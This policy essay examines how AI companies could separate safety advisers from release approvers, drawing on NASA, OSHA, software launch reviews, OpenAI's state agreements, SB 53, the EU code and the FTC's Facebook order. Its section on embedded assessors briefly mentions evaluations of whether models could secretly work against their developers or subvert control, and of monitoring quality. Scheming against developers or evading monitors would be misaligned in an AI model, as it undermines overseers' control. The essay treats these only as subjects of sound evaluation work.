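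The court allowed the consultation because Congress had not required separation for writing rules. It also thought it might be unrealistic to expect an official with such a huge, disorderly record "to isolate herself from the people with whom she worked". She would have needed a second staff to help her read it. But the court noted that the attorney had given her no evidence from outside the record, so the companies had at least been able to answer the facts she relied on.

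### NASA's technical authority

NASA has tried two ways of giving engineers authority over safety while keeping them involved in the work. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth in February 2003, killing seven astronauts. The inquiry into the 1986 Challenger accident had already criticised a "silent safety" system for lacking resources, independence and authority, so the Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected to find a vigorous safety organisation. It found only the remains of a once robust one. NASA's safety offices also relied on funding from the programmes they were supposed to check.

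Stephen Turcotte, a board member, said that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins," Graham Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters. According to Spaceflight Now, the authority would set technical standards, be the only body that could waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly, and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch.

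In August 2004 NASA appointed Admiral Walter Cantrell as its Independent Technical Authority. The agency later gave formal powers to experts called technical warrant holders. Some were responsible for a system, such as the orbiter or its engines, and others for an engineering discipline across NASA. They could not report to a programme manager or accept programme funding. They had the same authority as the manager on questions of human safety, and headquarters settled disagreements.

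The warrant holders still needed people close to the hardware, so they relied on "trusted agents" around the agency to collect and analyse data. They were also deeply involved in technical decisions. According to a statement published by SpaceRef, the task group that checked NASA's response to the accident thought the agency had met the intent of the board's management recommendations.

NASA began to replace the arrangement after about a year. Michael Griffin, who became its administrator in 2005, moved the authority into the engineering departments of NASA's centres and gave each project a chief engineer. NASA wanted the departments with the relevant expertise, rather than individual warrant holders, to be responsible for technical requirements. It also wanted to rebuild its engineering skills, and planned a group of senior Technical Fellows who would advise across the agency without formal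 authority.

Griffin kept the engineers and the programme managers in separate chains of command that met only in the administrator's office. Managers controlled spending and schedules but could not change the safety requirements, which the engineers set.

NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explains how this works on a project. The chief engineer sits on the project's decision boards in two roles. In ordinary discussion, the engineer gives advice that the project may ignore. But if the project wants to waive one of the technical authority's requirements, the authority's answer is binding unless a higher level overturns it. The chief engineer must consult specialists and give the engineering community's view, not a personal opinion.

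At NASA, a project does not pay its chief engineer, and managers in the centre's engineering organisation sign the engineer's performance appraisal. The *Technical Authority Process* bars engineers paid by a project from holding technical authority over it, however expert they are. NASA also applies the principle that "an individual cannot grade his or her own work".

So NASA moved the authority much closer to the daily work but kept it independent of the project's money and managers. An AI company could do the same by letting a biology specialist attend product meetings and rule on exceptions to the safety framework, as long as nobody responsible for the launch controlled the specialist's pay. Someone other than the engineer who built the filter would still have to make the ruling.

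At NASA, if the chief engineer formally dissents, the project manager may proceed "at risk" while higher levels resolve the dispute, provided those levels know beforehand. This can be sensible for a design choice months before a flight, because the project can still reverse it. It would be dangerous for an AI company to apply the same rule to a public release, because the model would already be public before the dispute was resolved.

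It is hard to tell whether either version made the shuttle safer. NASA lost two shuttles in the 113 flights up to and including Columbia's last, and none in the 22 flights between then and the fleet's retirement in 2011. At the old rate of loss, the chance of completing those 22 flights safely would still have been about two in three. NASA also changed the shuttle's hardware and inspections, which may account for any improvement. NASA's redesign of the first version is better evidence that the agency found it awkward to run than that it was unsafe.

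The arrangement is still changing. In May 2026, NASA announced that its associate administrator would also serve as chief engineer (NASA, 2026). The associate administrator does not supervise the heads of NASA's missions, who now report directly to the administrator, but does supervise the directors of NASA's centres. The agency's most senior engineer therefore has a great deal of other management work.

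### Separate agencies for inspectors and judges

Congress separated roles more completely when it passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970. Unions wanted a single agency in the Department of Labor to write safety rules, enforce them and decide disputes. Businesses wanted separate bodies for writing rules and deciding disputes. Under the compromise, OSHA writes the rules, inspects workplaces and proposes fines, while the independent Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC) decides cases that employers contest.

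An employer has 15 working days to contest a citation. A commission judge then hears the case, and any of the three commissioners can send the judge's decision to the full commission for review. After that, the case can go to a federal appeals court.

The commission sees only a small part of what OSHA sees. In fiscal year 2025, OSHA completed 30,283 inspections and the commission's judges received 1,615 new cases, according to OSHRC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Budget and Justification* (2026). That is about one case for every 19 inspections. An AI company's release reviewers would face a similar gap if they saw only finished reports while the safety team saw every failed test.

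The two agencies soon disagreed about their powers. In one case, OSHA cited a railway and then decided to withdraw the citation. The workers' union objected, and the commission told its judge to consider the objection. In *Cuyahoga Valley Railway Co. v. United Transportation Union* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held that OSHA alone could decide whether to drop a case, because the commission's role was to judge disputes.

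The longest quarrel was over who interprets an unclear rule. OSHA had cited a steel company under a rule on protecting workers at coke ovens, which give off toxic fumes. OSHA thought the rule required the company to make sure workers' respirators fit, while the commission thought it required only training in how to use them.

In *Martin v. OSHRC* (1991), a unanimous Supreme Court told courts to accept OSHA's interpretation of a rule if it was reasonable. OSHA was better placed than the review commission to judge how an interpretation would work in practice, because it had written the rule and its inspectors dealt with far more problems. Congress had also wanted one official to answer for both writing the rules and making them work. The Court did not extend this deference to arguments that OSHA's lawyers first raised in court.

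The quarrel continued after *Martin*. After an explosion injured 87 people at a fertiliser plant, OSHA proposed a separate $50,000 fine for each of them, $4.35 million in all. The commission rejected the per-employee fines in 1995, arguing that *Martin* covered OSHA's own rules but not the broader duty that Congress had written into the act. A federal appeals court upheld the result in 1997 on the narrower ground that the act plainly did not allow a fine per employee. Mintz, who was a senior OSHA lawyer from 1970 to 1982, criticises the commission for reopening a question he thinks the Supreme Court had settled.

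The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure, had examined the split before *Martin*. In *The Split-Enforcement Model for Agency Adjudication* (1986), it could not establish whether separate agencies decided cases more fairly than a single agency with internal separation, and took no position on which was better. It did find that Congress had caused unnecessary conflict by failing to specify who decided questions of law and policy, and recommended that the body deciding cases should generally accept the rule-writer's interpretation unless it was arbitrary or unlawful.

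In 1986, ACUS thought that a similar split in mine safety, which Congress created in 1977, had largely avoided these conflicts. But *Allocation of Authority Under the Mine Act* (Schumann, 1996) described a dispute over whether the mine-safety commission had to defer to the Secretary of Labor on policy questions, as a court would.

An AI company that separates its release reviewers from its safety team needs to decide in advance who interprets its safety framework. Suppose the framework requires a filter to stop "nearly all" dangerous requests, and the safety team takes this to mean 95 per cent while the reviewers take it to mean 99.9 per cent. Without a rule about whose interpretation applies, they could spend the weeks before each launch arguing about it.

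*Martin* would be a poor model for that rule. OSHA usually wants stricter enforcement, so deferring to it rarely weakens protection for workers. But a safety team that has helped with a launch may prefer the lenient reading, and reviewers who had to accept any reasonable interpretation could do little to reject it. It would be better for someone without a stake in the launch to settle the meaning before the test results arrive.

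Some critics blame the split for OSHA's weak enforcement. Mintz accepts that the commission has blocked important enforcement efforts but doubts that a single agency would have done much better. The Secretary of Labor would probably have made that agency's final decisions, but could not have freely consulted OSHA's staff about a case and would not necessarily have known more about safety than the commission.

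The commission has also become very slow at the top. The table shows cases awaiting a decision by its members.

| Fiscal year | Cases resolved | Pending at year end | Average age of pending cases | Share older than two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 17 | 20 | 12 months | 18% |
| 2024 | 0 | 32 | 16 months | 22% |
| 2025 | 1 | 33 | 26 months | 59% |

The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC) needs at least two members to decide a case. It had one for the first seven months of the 2025 fiscal year and none for the rest. The only case it resolved that year was a settlement. One new member arrived in November 2025. In July 2026, 36 cases were still waiting for the members, who resolved none that month, according to OSHRC's *Commission Monthly Case Activity for July 2026* (2026).

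Most of this delay arose because the commission members' seats were empty, not because the commission is separate from OSHA. The commission's judges, who are also independent of OSHA, disposed of 1,753 cases in the 2025 fiscal year and finished 96 per cent of ordinary cases within 17 months. But a few vacancies can stop the work of a small separate body altogether. Bloomberg Government's *Mine-Safety Agency Shakeup Will Bring Backlog to Review Process* (2026) reports that the mine-safety commission was due to lose its quorum in August 2026, as the administration had dismissed one member and two other terms were about to expire.

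Who suffers from such a delay depends on what happens in the meantime. While a case waits, the employer does not have to pay the fine or fix the hazard (Investigate Midwest, *Federal worker-safety commission has zero members as backlog grows*, 2025). Similarly, OpenAI's rules let the chief executive decide on a release without a recommendation from its reviewers, the Safety Advisory Group. If a release required the reviewers' approval, a vacancy would hold up the launch, and managers would have a strong reason to fill the post quickly, though perhaps with someone agreeable.

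In the early 1990s, Congress considered moving all decisions on contested civil penalties from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to the National Transportation Safety Board, but moved only cases involving pilots, flight engineers, mechanics and repair staff. The FAA had a conflict of interest because it employs air traffic controllers, and blaming a pilot for an accident could protect it from a lawsuit. Congress left other cases with the FAA because it found no evidence of unfairness and thought the safety board lacked the FAA's expertise. A company could likewise limit outside review to decisions in which its own staff have an obvious stake, such as judging a safeguard they built.

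### Approval from outside a software team

Software companies have more data on the drawbacks of outside approval because they make changes so often. DORA, a research programme now owned by Google, surveys people who build and run software. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) draws on four years of DORA's surveys, with more than 23,000 responses from over 2,000 organisations.

The researchers asked how teams approved changes before releasing them. Some teams needed approval from a manager or an outside board for every change, and others only for risky ones. Some relied on review by fellow engineers, and some had no approval process. They compared the answers with how often teams released changes, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly teams restored service after a failure, and what share of changes failed.

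Teams that needed outside approval for every change released less often, took longer to get changes to users and recovered more slowly, yet their changes were no less likely to fail. Teams with peer review or no approval process performed better overall. DORA's 2019 report, with about 1,000 respondents, also found no evidence that formal outside review was associated with fewer failures. Teams with heavy approval processes were 2.6 times as likely to be among the low performers.

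The finding about speed is unsurprising, and speed is part of how DORA defines good performance. The failure rates are more informative, but a survey cannot show what caused them. An organisation with fragile systems may add outside approval because its changes keep failing. If the approval then lowered its failure rate to the average, the survey would find no difference and the approval would look useless. Respondents also reported their own teams' results. The researchers recruited many of them through professional networks, so the sample may not represent the industry.

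DORA's results are a better argument against approvers who are far removed from the work than against separate approval itself. A manager who approves forty changes in an afternoon can hardly understand them all. A fellow engineer who reads the code knows enough to find a mistake. Peer review also keeps some separation, because the reviewer did not write the change, although the reviewer and author usually share a manager and a deadline.

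Google's launch coordination engineers both advised product teams and approved their launches. Singh, Kirsch and Rau (2016) describe them in *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, a chapter in Google's book on keeping its services running. These engineers checked new products against Google's reliability standards, suggested improvements, helped teams work together, and signed off launches they considered safe. They belonged to the reliability department rather than the product team, so their managers rewarded them for preventing failures.

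One experienced engineer took 350 launches through the team's checklist in three and a half years. The team averaged about five engineers and handled more than 1,500 launches in that time. Because the engineers saw so many products, they could warn one product team about a mistake another had already made. The checklist preserved some of this knowledge when engineers left, and ideally each question on it came from an earlier launch that had gone wrong.

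Google still struggled with delay. It introduced a shorter checklist for low-risk launches, which made up 30 per cent of reviews by 2008. Yet by 2009, the difficulty of launching even a small service had become a legend inside the company, according to the chapter. The chapter was written by people who worked at Google, and it does not compare these launches with similar ones that had separate advisers and approvers. It therefore shows that combined roles can handle a large volume of work, but not that they catch more faults.

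Most of these software changes were also reversible. An engineer can release a change to one per cent of users, watch for errors and undo it within minutes. Quick recovery may then protect users better than a long review before release.

Companies can release some AI models gradually too. They can limit access to a model that runs on their own computers, or withdraw it. But they cannot recall a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, once people have downloaded copies. They also cannot take back instructions for making a weapon once a user has them. A model's failures may also take months to appear, whereas users usually complain about a broken website the same day.

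Google's engineers also learned which questions to ask from frequent, small failures. An AI company cannot safely learn about catastrophic misuse that way. The software evidence is most useful for routine model changes that the company can quickly undo, and much weaker for a first release with a dangerous new capability.

### Keeping knowledge available to reviewers

A company that separates advice from approval can still give the approver much of what the advisers know. The simplest way is to have the advisers appear as witnesses at a recorded meeting, where the approver can ask them which tests they dropped and which result worries them most, while outside testers listen and respond. Some candour is lost, because an engineer may not want to voice a half-formed doubt in front of a manager or on a record that a court could later obtain.

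Written questions suit technical details that nobody can reliably recall. Everyone involved can read and correct the answers, and the next reviewer can reuse them. But if each answer takes two working days, five rounds of questions add two weeks to a launch. A cautious team may also answer only the exact question, so the reviewer has to know what to ask. Both sides could clear up misunderstandings in a short call and put a note of it in the file.

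Rotation keeps reviewers' practical knowledge up to date. A specialist could help build safeguards for one model and review a different team's model the following year. But specialists would have less depth of knowledge, since they would leave each project just as they came to know it well. They might also review colleagues too leniently if those colleagues would soon be reviewing them, as in the immigration service that the Supreme Court criticised in *Wong Yang Sung*. And if the company reuses its safeguards, specialists could end up reviewing a filter they built themselves, and someone else would have to take over.

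The most expensive remedy is a second reviewer who has not worked on the model. This person needs the raw test results as well as the builders' report, and should start early. A reviewer who reads results one day a week during a twelve-week development period uses twelve working days and is ready when the launch review begins. Doing the same work at the end could delay the launch by more than two weeks.

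A second reviewer who starts early will be tempted to help the product team. A reviewer who notices a serious flaw in week three should report it, and can do so in writing without designing the repair. Even so, if a company has only two experts on biological misuse, keeping one for the review halves the expertise available to the product team. The company might reasonably use a second reviewer only for decisions it cannot undo, such as publishing a model's weights.

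## Which kinds of independence can be enforced, and by whom

A company that keeps a second reviewer away from a model this year can move that person to the product team next year, when a launch is running late. The arrangement will last only if someone other than the chief executive can insist on it. Several authorities, including state attorneys general, the European Commission and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), now have some power over how AI companies govern themselves. But no agreement, law or code that applies to the large developers appears to stop one person from advising on a model and then helping to approve its release. Most of these texts regulate the board, or require a company to publish its own rules and follow them.

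### OpenAI's agreements with two states

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could review its 2025 restructuring. That September, after several young people who had used ChatGPT died, the two officials told OpenAI's board that its charitable mission required safe deployment and that their offices would enforce this, according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025). The next month, they let the restructuring go ahead in return for commitments from OpenAI.

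The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company's directors and the members of the Safety and Security Committee to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. A breach would be hard to prove because the duty concerns motive. A director who wants a profitable launch can say that the evidence of safety was strong enough, and may sincerely believe it. An attorney general would probably need emails or minutes in which directors weighed revenue against a safety concern.

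The committee's power to halt a release is more concrete. The committee can stop a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the launch, so it can still act if the company makes a lenient finding that a model has not reached the High level. A contract between the nonprofit and the company must also give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published that contract, so the public does not know what happens if Sam Altman refuses a request for delay. California's attorney general should know, because OpenAI has to send the office the contract and any important amendments.

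Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett calls the committee's role "pretty active" in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). He also considers it unusual for a nonprofit with a minority stake to oversee a company this way.

The memorandum contains no rules about the staff below the committee. It does not mention the Safety Advisory Group, the reporting lines of safety teams, or people who work on a model and later help approve it. An engineer could design a filter, write the report on it, and join the group's vote without OpenAI breaching the agreement.

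The nonprofit could also improve its oversight by using a term that requires the company to give it, free of charge, the staff and other resources it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could ask for two or three technical specialists of its own under this term, and the company could not simply refuse. But most members of the nonprofit's board also sit on the company's board.

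OpenAI judges its own independence in some respects. The company's board decides which of its directors count as independent. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duty to the mission from the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

If OpenAI broke the agreement, California could take it to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no penalty, so the attorney general would probably ask for an order to comply. The attorney general could also argue that the state's consent to the restructuring no longer holds, because it depended on OpenAI having given accurate information. But few courts would want to unwind a restructuring after investors had put billions of dollars into the new company. OpenAI's directors used a similarly drastic power when they dismissed Altman in 2023, but they could not prevent his return.

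Other people would find it hard to enforce the agreement themselves. In April 2025 California's attorney general refused to make Elon Musk a relator, a private person who may sue in the state's name, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), filed in federal court. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". An employee who saw a breach would probably have to persuade one of these two officials to act.

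OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet California's officials every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. The attorney general may also hire experts at OpenAI's expense, but only to review large transactions such as a change of control. Releasing a model does not trigger such a review, even if the model is dangerous.

The Not For Private Gain coalition checked OpenAI's compliance term by term in September 2026. It accepted that the committee had its halting power, since the committee had already obtained delays. It considered OpenAI potentially in breach of three other terms, which require safety decisions based only on the mission, resources for the nonprofit, and a majority of independent directors. Altman is the only director who works for the company, but by the coalition's count, most directors have business ties to OpenAI or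 financial interests in the AI industry. For example, two directors who joined in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. OpenAI had also not yet published its first annual mission report, which was due soon.

The agreement gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. Paul Christiano's appointment on 9 September met this requirement about six weeks before the deadline, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site that graded the agreement's first year. Two of the eleven directors now sit only on the nonprofit's board.

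Neither state is known to have gone to court over the agreement. California's attorney general has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, which might lead to the first real test of either the agreement or the state's AI safety law.

### State laws that enforce a company's own rules

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company reviews risk before deployment, how it uses outside assessors, and which internal governance practices make sure staff follow the rules. The law lets the company decide what those practices are.

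However, the company must then do what it has published, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. Only the attorney general can sue for a breach, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If OpenAI wrote in its legal framework that nobody who built a safeguard would vote on its release, a vote by the builder would break state law. OpenAI currently makes no such promise.

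This gives companies a reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for deciding whether safeguards are sufficient, while the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to comply with SB 53, omits this. In the second framework, OpenAI also weakens its language on outside experts, writing only that it "may solicit and obtain input" from them.

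The legal document refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework, so a prosecutor could argue that the appendix is part of what OpenAI must obey. OpenAI could reply that telling readers where to find more information is not a promise. California could settle this by requiring companies to put all their release rules in the legal document itself.

The first well-known allegation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with that level of cybersecurity skill. OpenAI interpreted the framework as requiring them only if the model could also act on its own for long periods. The group replied that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release (Fortune, 2026). Tyler Johnston, the group's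 founder, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but no penalty has become public. OpenAI published its narrower legal framework three months after the allegation, though nobody has shown that the allegation led to the change.

SB 53 gives some protection from dismissal to employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with authority over them.

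An employee can sue without waiting for the attorney general. If the employee shows that a report contributed to the dismissal, the company, which has the personnel files, must meet the demanding standard of clear and convincing evidence to prove that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons.

The law protects the reviewer's report but not the reviewer's vote. A reviewer who merely finds a safeguard unconvincing and is moved to other work six months later may have no case. A reviewer has a stronger case if they wrote to a manager that a release would put the public in specific and substantial danger, and had reasonable cause to believe it. The rule might therefore encourage reviewers to put serious objections in writing.

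Karl Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, cites OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff in October 2026 as evidence that it is dangerous to let AI companies police themselves (*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, 2026). He published the argument four days after the researchers' open letter. OpenAI denies dismissing the three for raising safety concerns. A lawsuit under SB 53 could force the company to prove its reasons, but none of the three is known to have filed one.

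New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, so nobody has enforced either yet. New York's law follows California's model, with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting a critical safety incident and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Neither law appears to contain a rule about staff who both advise on safety and approve releases.

Illinois adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An auditor could notice that a company had broken a promise long before a prosecutor would hear about it. But an audit against a company's own framework can only check the rules that framework contains. If it doesn't require separate roles, a company could pass every year even though the same engineer built, tested and approved its safeguards.

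### The European code's separate executive

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which the EU published in July 2025. The code's eighth safety and security commitment commits companies to allocating responsibility for risk, and comes closer to a rule of separation than anything in the American texts.

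The commitment resembles the three lines model. It asks companies to assign four kinds of responsibility, and it describes an arrangement that the EU will presume to be good enough:

| Responsibility | Who would hold it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages risk | A committee of the board or another independent body |
| Owning the risk | The executives who run research or product development |
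| Supporting and monitoring risk management | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development |
| Assuring the board that the system works | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

The third row may be a problem for OpenAI, because Mia Glaese is in charge of both research and safety. If OpenAI treated Glaese as the executive who supports and monitors risk management, it could not rely on the presumption. It could name someone else, such as its chief compliance officer, or argue that another arrangement suits the company just as well, since the code allows different structures. OpenAI has not said publicly which executive has this role.

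The code still allows safety staff to both help with work and judge it. It makes the same executive responsible for "supporting" risk management, which is largely enabling work, and "monitoring" it, which means checking whether the work is good enough. It separates safety from research at the top of the company but does not address whether a specialist who helped with a filter may later judge it. Under a broader measure, companies should give risk staff suitable incentives and enough independence to make unbiased assessments, but the measure does not define how much independence is enough.

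The code also has companies explain to the EU's AI Office why they considered a model's remaining risks acceptable. The regulator can then compare these written reasons for the release with what happens afterwards.

The European Commission has been able to fine developers of these models since August 2026. The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, that would be €600 million, far more than California could collect for a single violation. The code is voluntary, so the fine would be for breaking the act. A company can decline to sign the code, as Meta did, but must then comply with the act in some other way. The Commission is not known to have fined anyone under these powers yet, and a company with a poor reporting line but no accident would be an unlikely first target.

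### The privacy committee at Facebook

The FTC went much further with Facebook in 2019. After the agency accused it of breaking an earlier privacy order, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new 20-year order. The settlement, which a federal court approved in April 2020, is probably the strongest American precedent for court-backed independence inside a technology company.

The order created a privacy committee of independent directors chosen by a separate nominating committee. Removing these directors required a supermajority, so Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, could not remove them alone even though he controlled a majority of the shareholder votes. The privacy committee had to approve the compliance officers who ran the company's privacy programme, and only the committee could remove them.

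Zuckerberg and the compliance officers had to certify separately, every quarter, that the programme complied with the order. Anyone who certified falsely could personally face civil and criminal penalties. Facebook also had to do a privacy review of every new or changed product before launch and record its decisions. An outside assessor, whom the FTC could approve or remove, would report to the privacy committee. The assessor would do its own testing instead of relying mainly on managers' claims.

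No AI company is known to be under an obligation this strong. Under the same terms, Altman could not dismiss OpenAI's head of safety, and an assessor whom OpenAI could not replace would test its release process. Yet even this order did not separate advising from approving. It protected the compliance officers from Zuckerberg, but it made them responsible both for the privacy programme and for certifying that it was working, so they were reporting on their own work, to which they were attached.

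Two of the FTC's five commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter, voted against the settlement. Chopra objected that it left the company's financial incentives unchanged. Slaughter's dismissal later led to *Trump v. Slaughter*.

In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Facebook had not fully complied. The outside assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. The FTC proposed to bar the company from launching new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme met every requirement. That would have given someone outside the company the power to hold up a release.

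Meta, Facebook's parent company, went to court to stop the change, arguing in part that the FTC could not constitutionally act as both prosecutor and judge. A federal judge refused to halt the proceeding in March 2024, but the FTC does not appear to have imposed the stricter terms since. In 2025 Meta began to automate many of its product risk reviews and cut jobs in the department that handled them. It said people would still review new and complicated issues.

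The assessor seems to have been useful, because it reported weaknesses that the FTC might not have found alone. The protected officers are harder to judge, because outsiders have little evidence of whether they or the privacy committee ever held back a product that Zuckerberg wanted to launch. The FTC took three years from the court's approval to propose a remedy for these weaknesses, a very long time compared with the life of an AI model.

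The FTC could seek similar terms from AI companies. In October 2026 it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and safeguards, and such investigations sometimes end in a settlement. The agency has less leverage at this stage than it had over Facebook, because it usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice without an earlier order or a specific rule. After *Slaughter*, a president can replace the commissioners at will, so enforcement of a 20-year order may depend on each new administration.

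### Audits of the release process

A company can write a good rule on separation and then ignore it. An internal auditor with the right access is well placed to detect this, because they can compare who built a safeguard with who reviewed it, read the messages between the two groups, and check who decided their bonuses.

The international standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors presume that auditors are not objective about an activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. But auditors may later examine something they advised on if the advice did not impair their objectivity. An AI company could adopt a similar rule for release reviewers. People who built a safeguard would automatically have to wait before reviewing it, and the company would decide case by case whether those who only commented on it could review it.

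A one-year gap may be too short if the company keeps reusing the same filter. It would make more sense to count from the builder's last substantial change to the filter, and to extend the gap for as long as the company relies on the builder's original design.

Internal audit is weakest when its findings are embarrassing. The board may keep the report confidential, and the chief executive may influence the audit budget. Outside auditors can give the public or a regulator findings to rely on, but the company usually pays them, and they may want to be hired again.

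Financial auditing has rules to protect auditors' independence. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the board's audit committee hires the auditor, and the lead partner must rotate off the audit after five years. A firm also may not audit a company if the company's chief executive or chief financial officer worked on its audit for that firm within the past year. Regulators inspect the larger audit firms and can punish them. AI evaluators have no regulator of this kind.

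It is also unclear who should conduct AI assessments. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on a developer's proposals for governing frontier AI, notes that there are only about five frontier companies. A government-run assessor might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. It would not risk losing clients over a harsh report, although the companies it assessed could hire away its staff.

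### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Outside testers used to see a model mainly when it was almost ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Assessors need to work inside the company for a while to examine these procedures.

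In September 2026 Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's first programme, announced on 16 November, is more limited. The table is based on the assessors' announcements and on *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which quotes OpenAI's descriptions of their work.

| Assessor | Main task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
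| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the quality of its monitoring |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
| Goodfire | Analysis of what happens inside models, to help OpenAI monitor and correct training |

None of these tasks includes checking who advised on a safeguard and who approved it, and the assessors cannot block a release. They could still learn something about separation. Transluce, for example, may read documents from OpenAI's safety cases and might notice that the people who wrote a test also chose its pass mark.

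Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms unusually clearly. Transluce staff work on site at OpenAI for six weeks from early December. OpenAI pays for computing and equipment but does not pay Transluce. Each embedded staff member needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. OpenAI can also ask to redact non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside the company.

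Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or directly to the committee if necessary. The committee will also receive the unredacted report. This makes the committee less dependent on managers for information. If Transluce found a serious flaw in a test, the directors would hear about it even if OpenAI removed the evidence from the public version.

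Apollo Research has a project in which six people work inside OpenAI for four months. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasises Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask for redactions, but it can't do so merely because a finding is unfavourable.

The rules on talking to staff are the biggest obstacle to checking whether safety advice is separate from release approval. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to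 speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells an assessor that the builder of a filter privately lobbied the chair of the Safety Advisory Group in a corridor. That conversation would leave no document, so Apollo could probably report it only if OpenAI confirmed it. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions.

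The assessors also have a double role. Apollo previously worked with OpenAI to test methods of training models not to scheme, and will now assess whether training gave models a reason to subvert control. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the company down. Goodfire's work may be very valuable, but most of it supports OpenAI's researchers, and it would be a mistake to count it as an independent check on the result.

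The protocols OpenAI announced for the programme include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period can stop a former employee from assessing old colleagues soon after leaving, or an assessor from taking a job at the company as soon as the report is finished. How much it helps depends on its length and on whether it covers consulting and job offers as well as employment.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds gaps in AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations that Transluce will use to document its working conditions. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who has given his shares in the company to his sister and receives a generous job offer from the company halfway through the assessment. A disclosure form covering only current jobs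 and shares would reveal neither the gift nor the offer.

Bak-Coleman also argues that the standard cannot address assessors' fear of losing future access. Transluce hopes for a broader assessment in early 2027, but the terms are not settled and OpenAI will decide how much access to give. An assessor in that position has a reason to soften its criticism, even if it accepts no money.

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had reduced the scope of the assessment to "one part of one model's training", as quoted by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a firm conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

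The disagreement became public within three weeks of the announcement, which is some evidence that Apollo's right to describe its own limits is worth having. But Apollo does not seem able to make OpenAI widen access. A regulator with the power to demand documents could, and perhaps the Safety and Security Committee could too, by using its approval right.

### Rules an outsider could check

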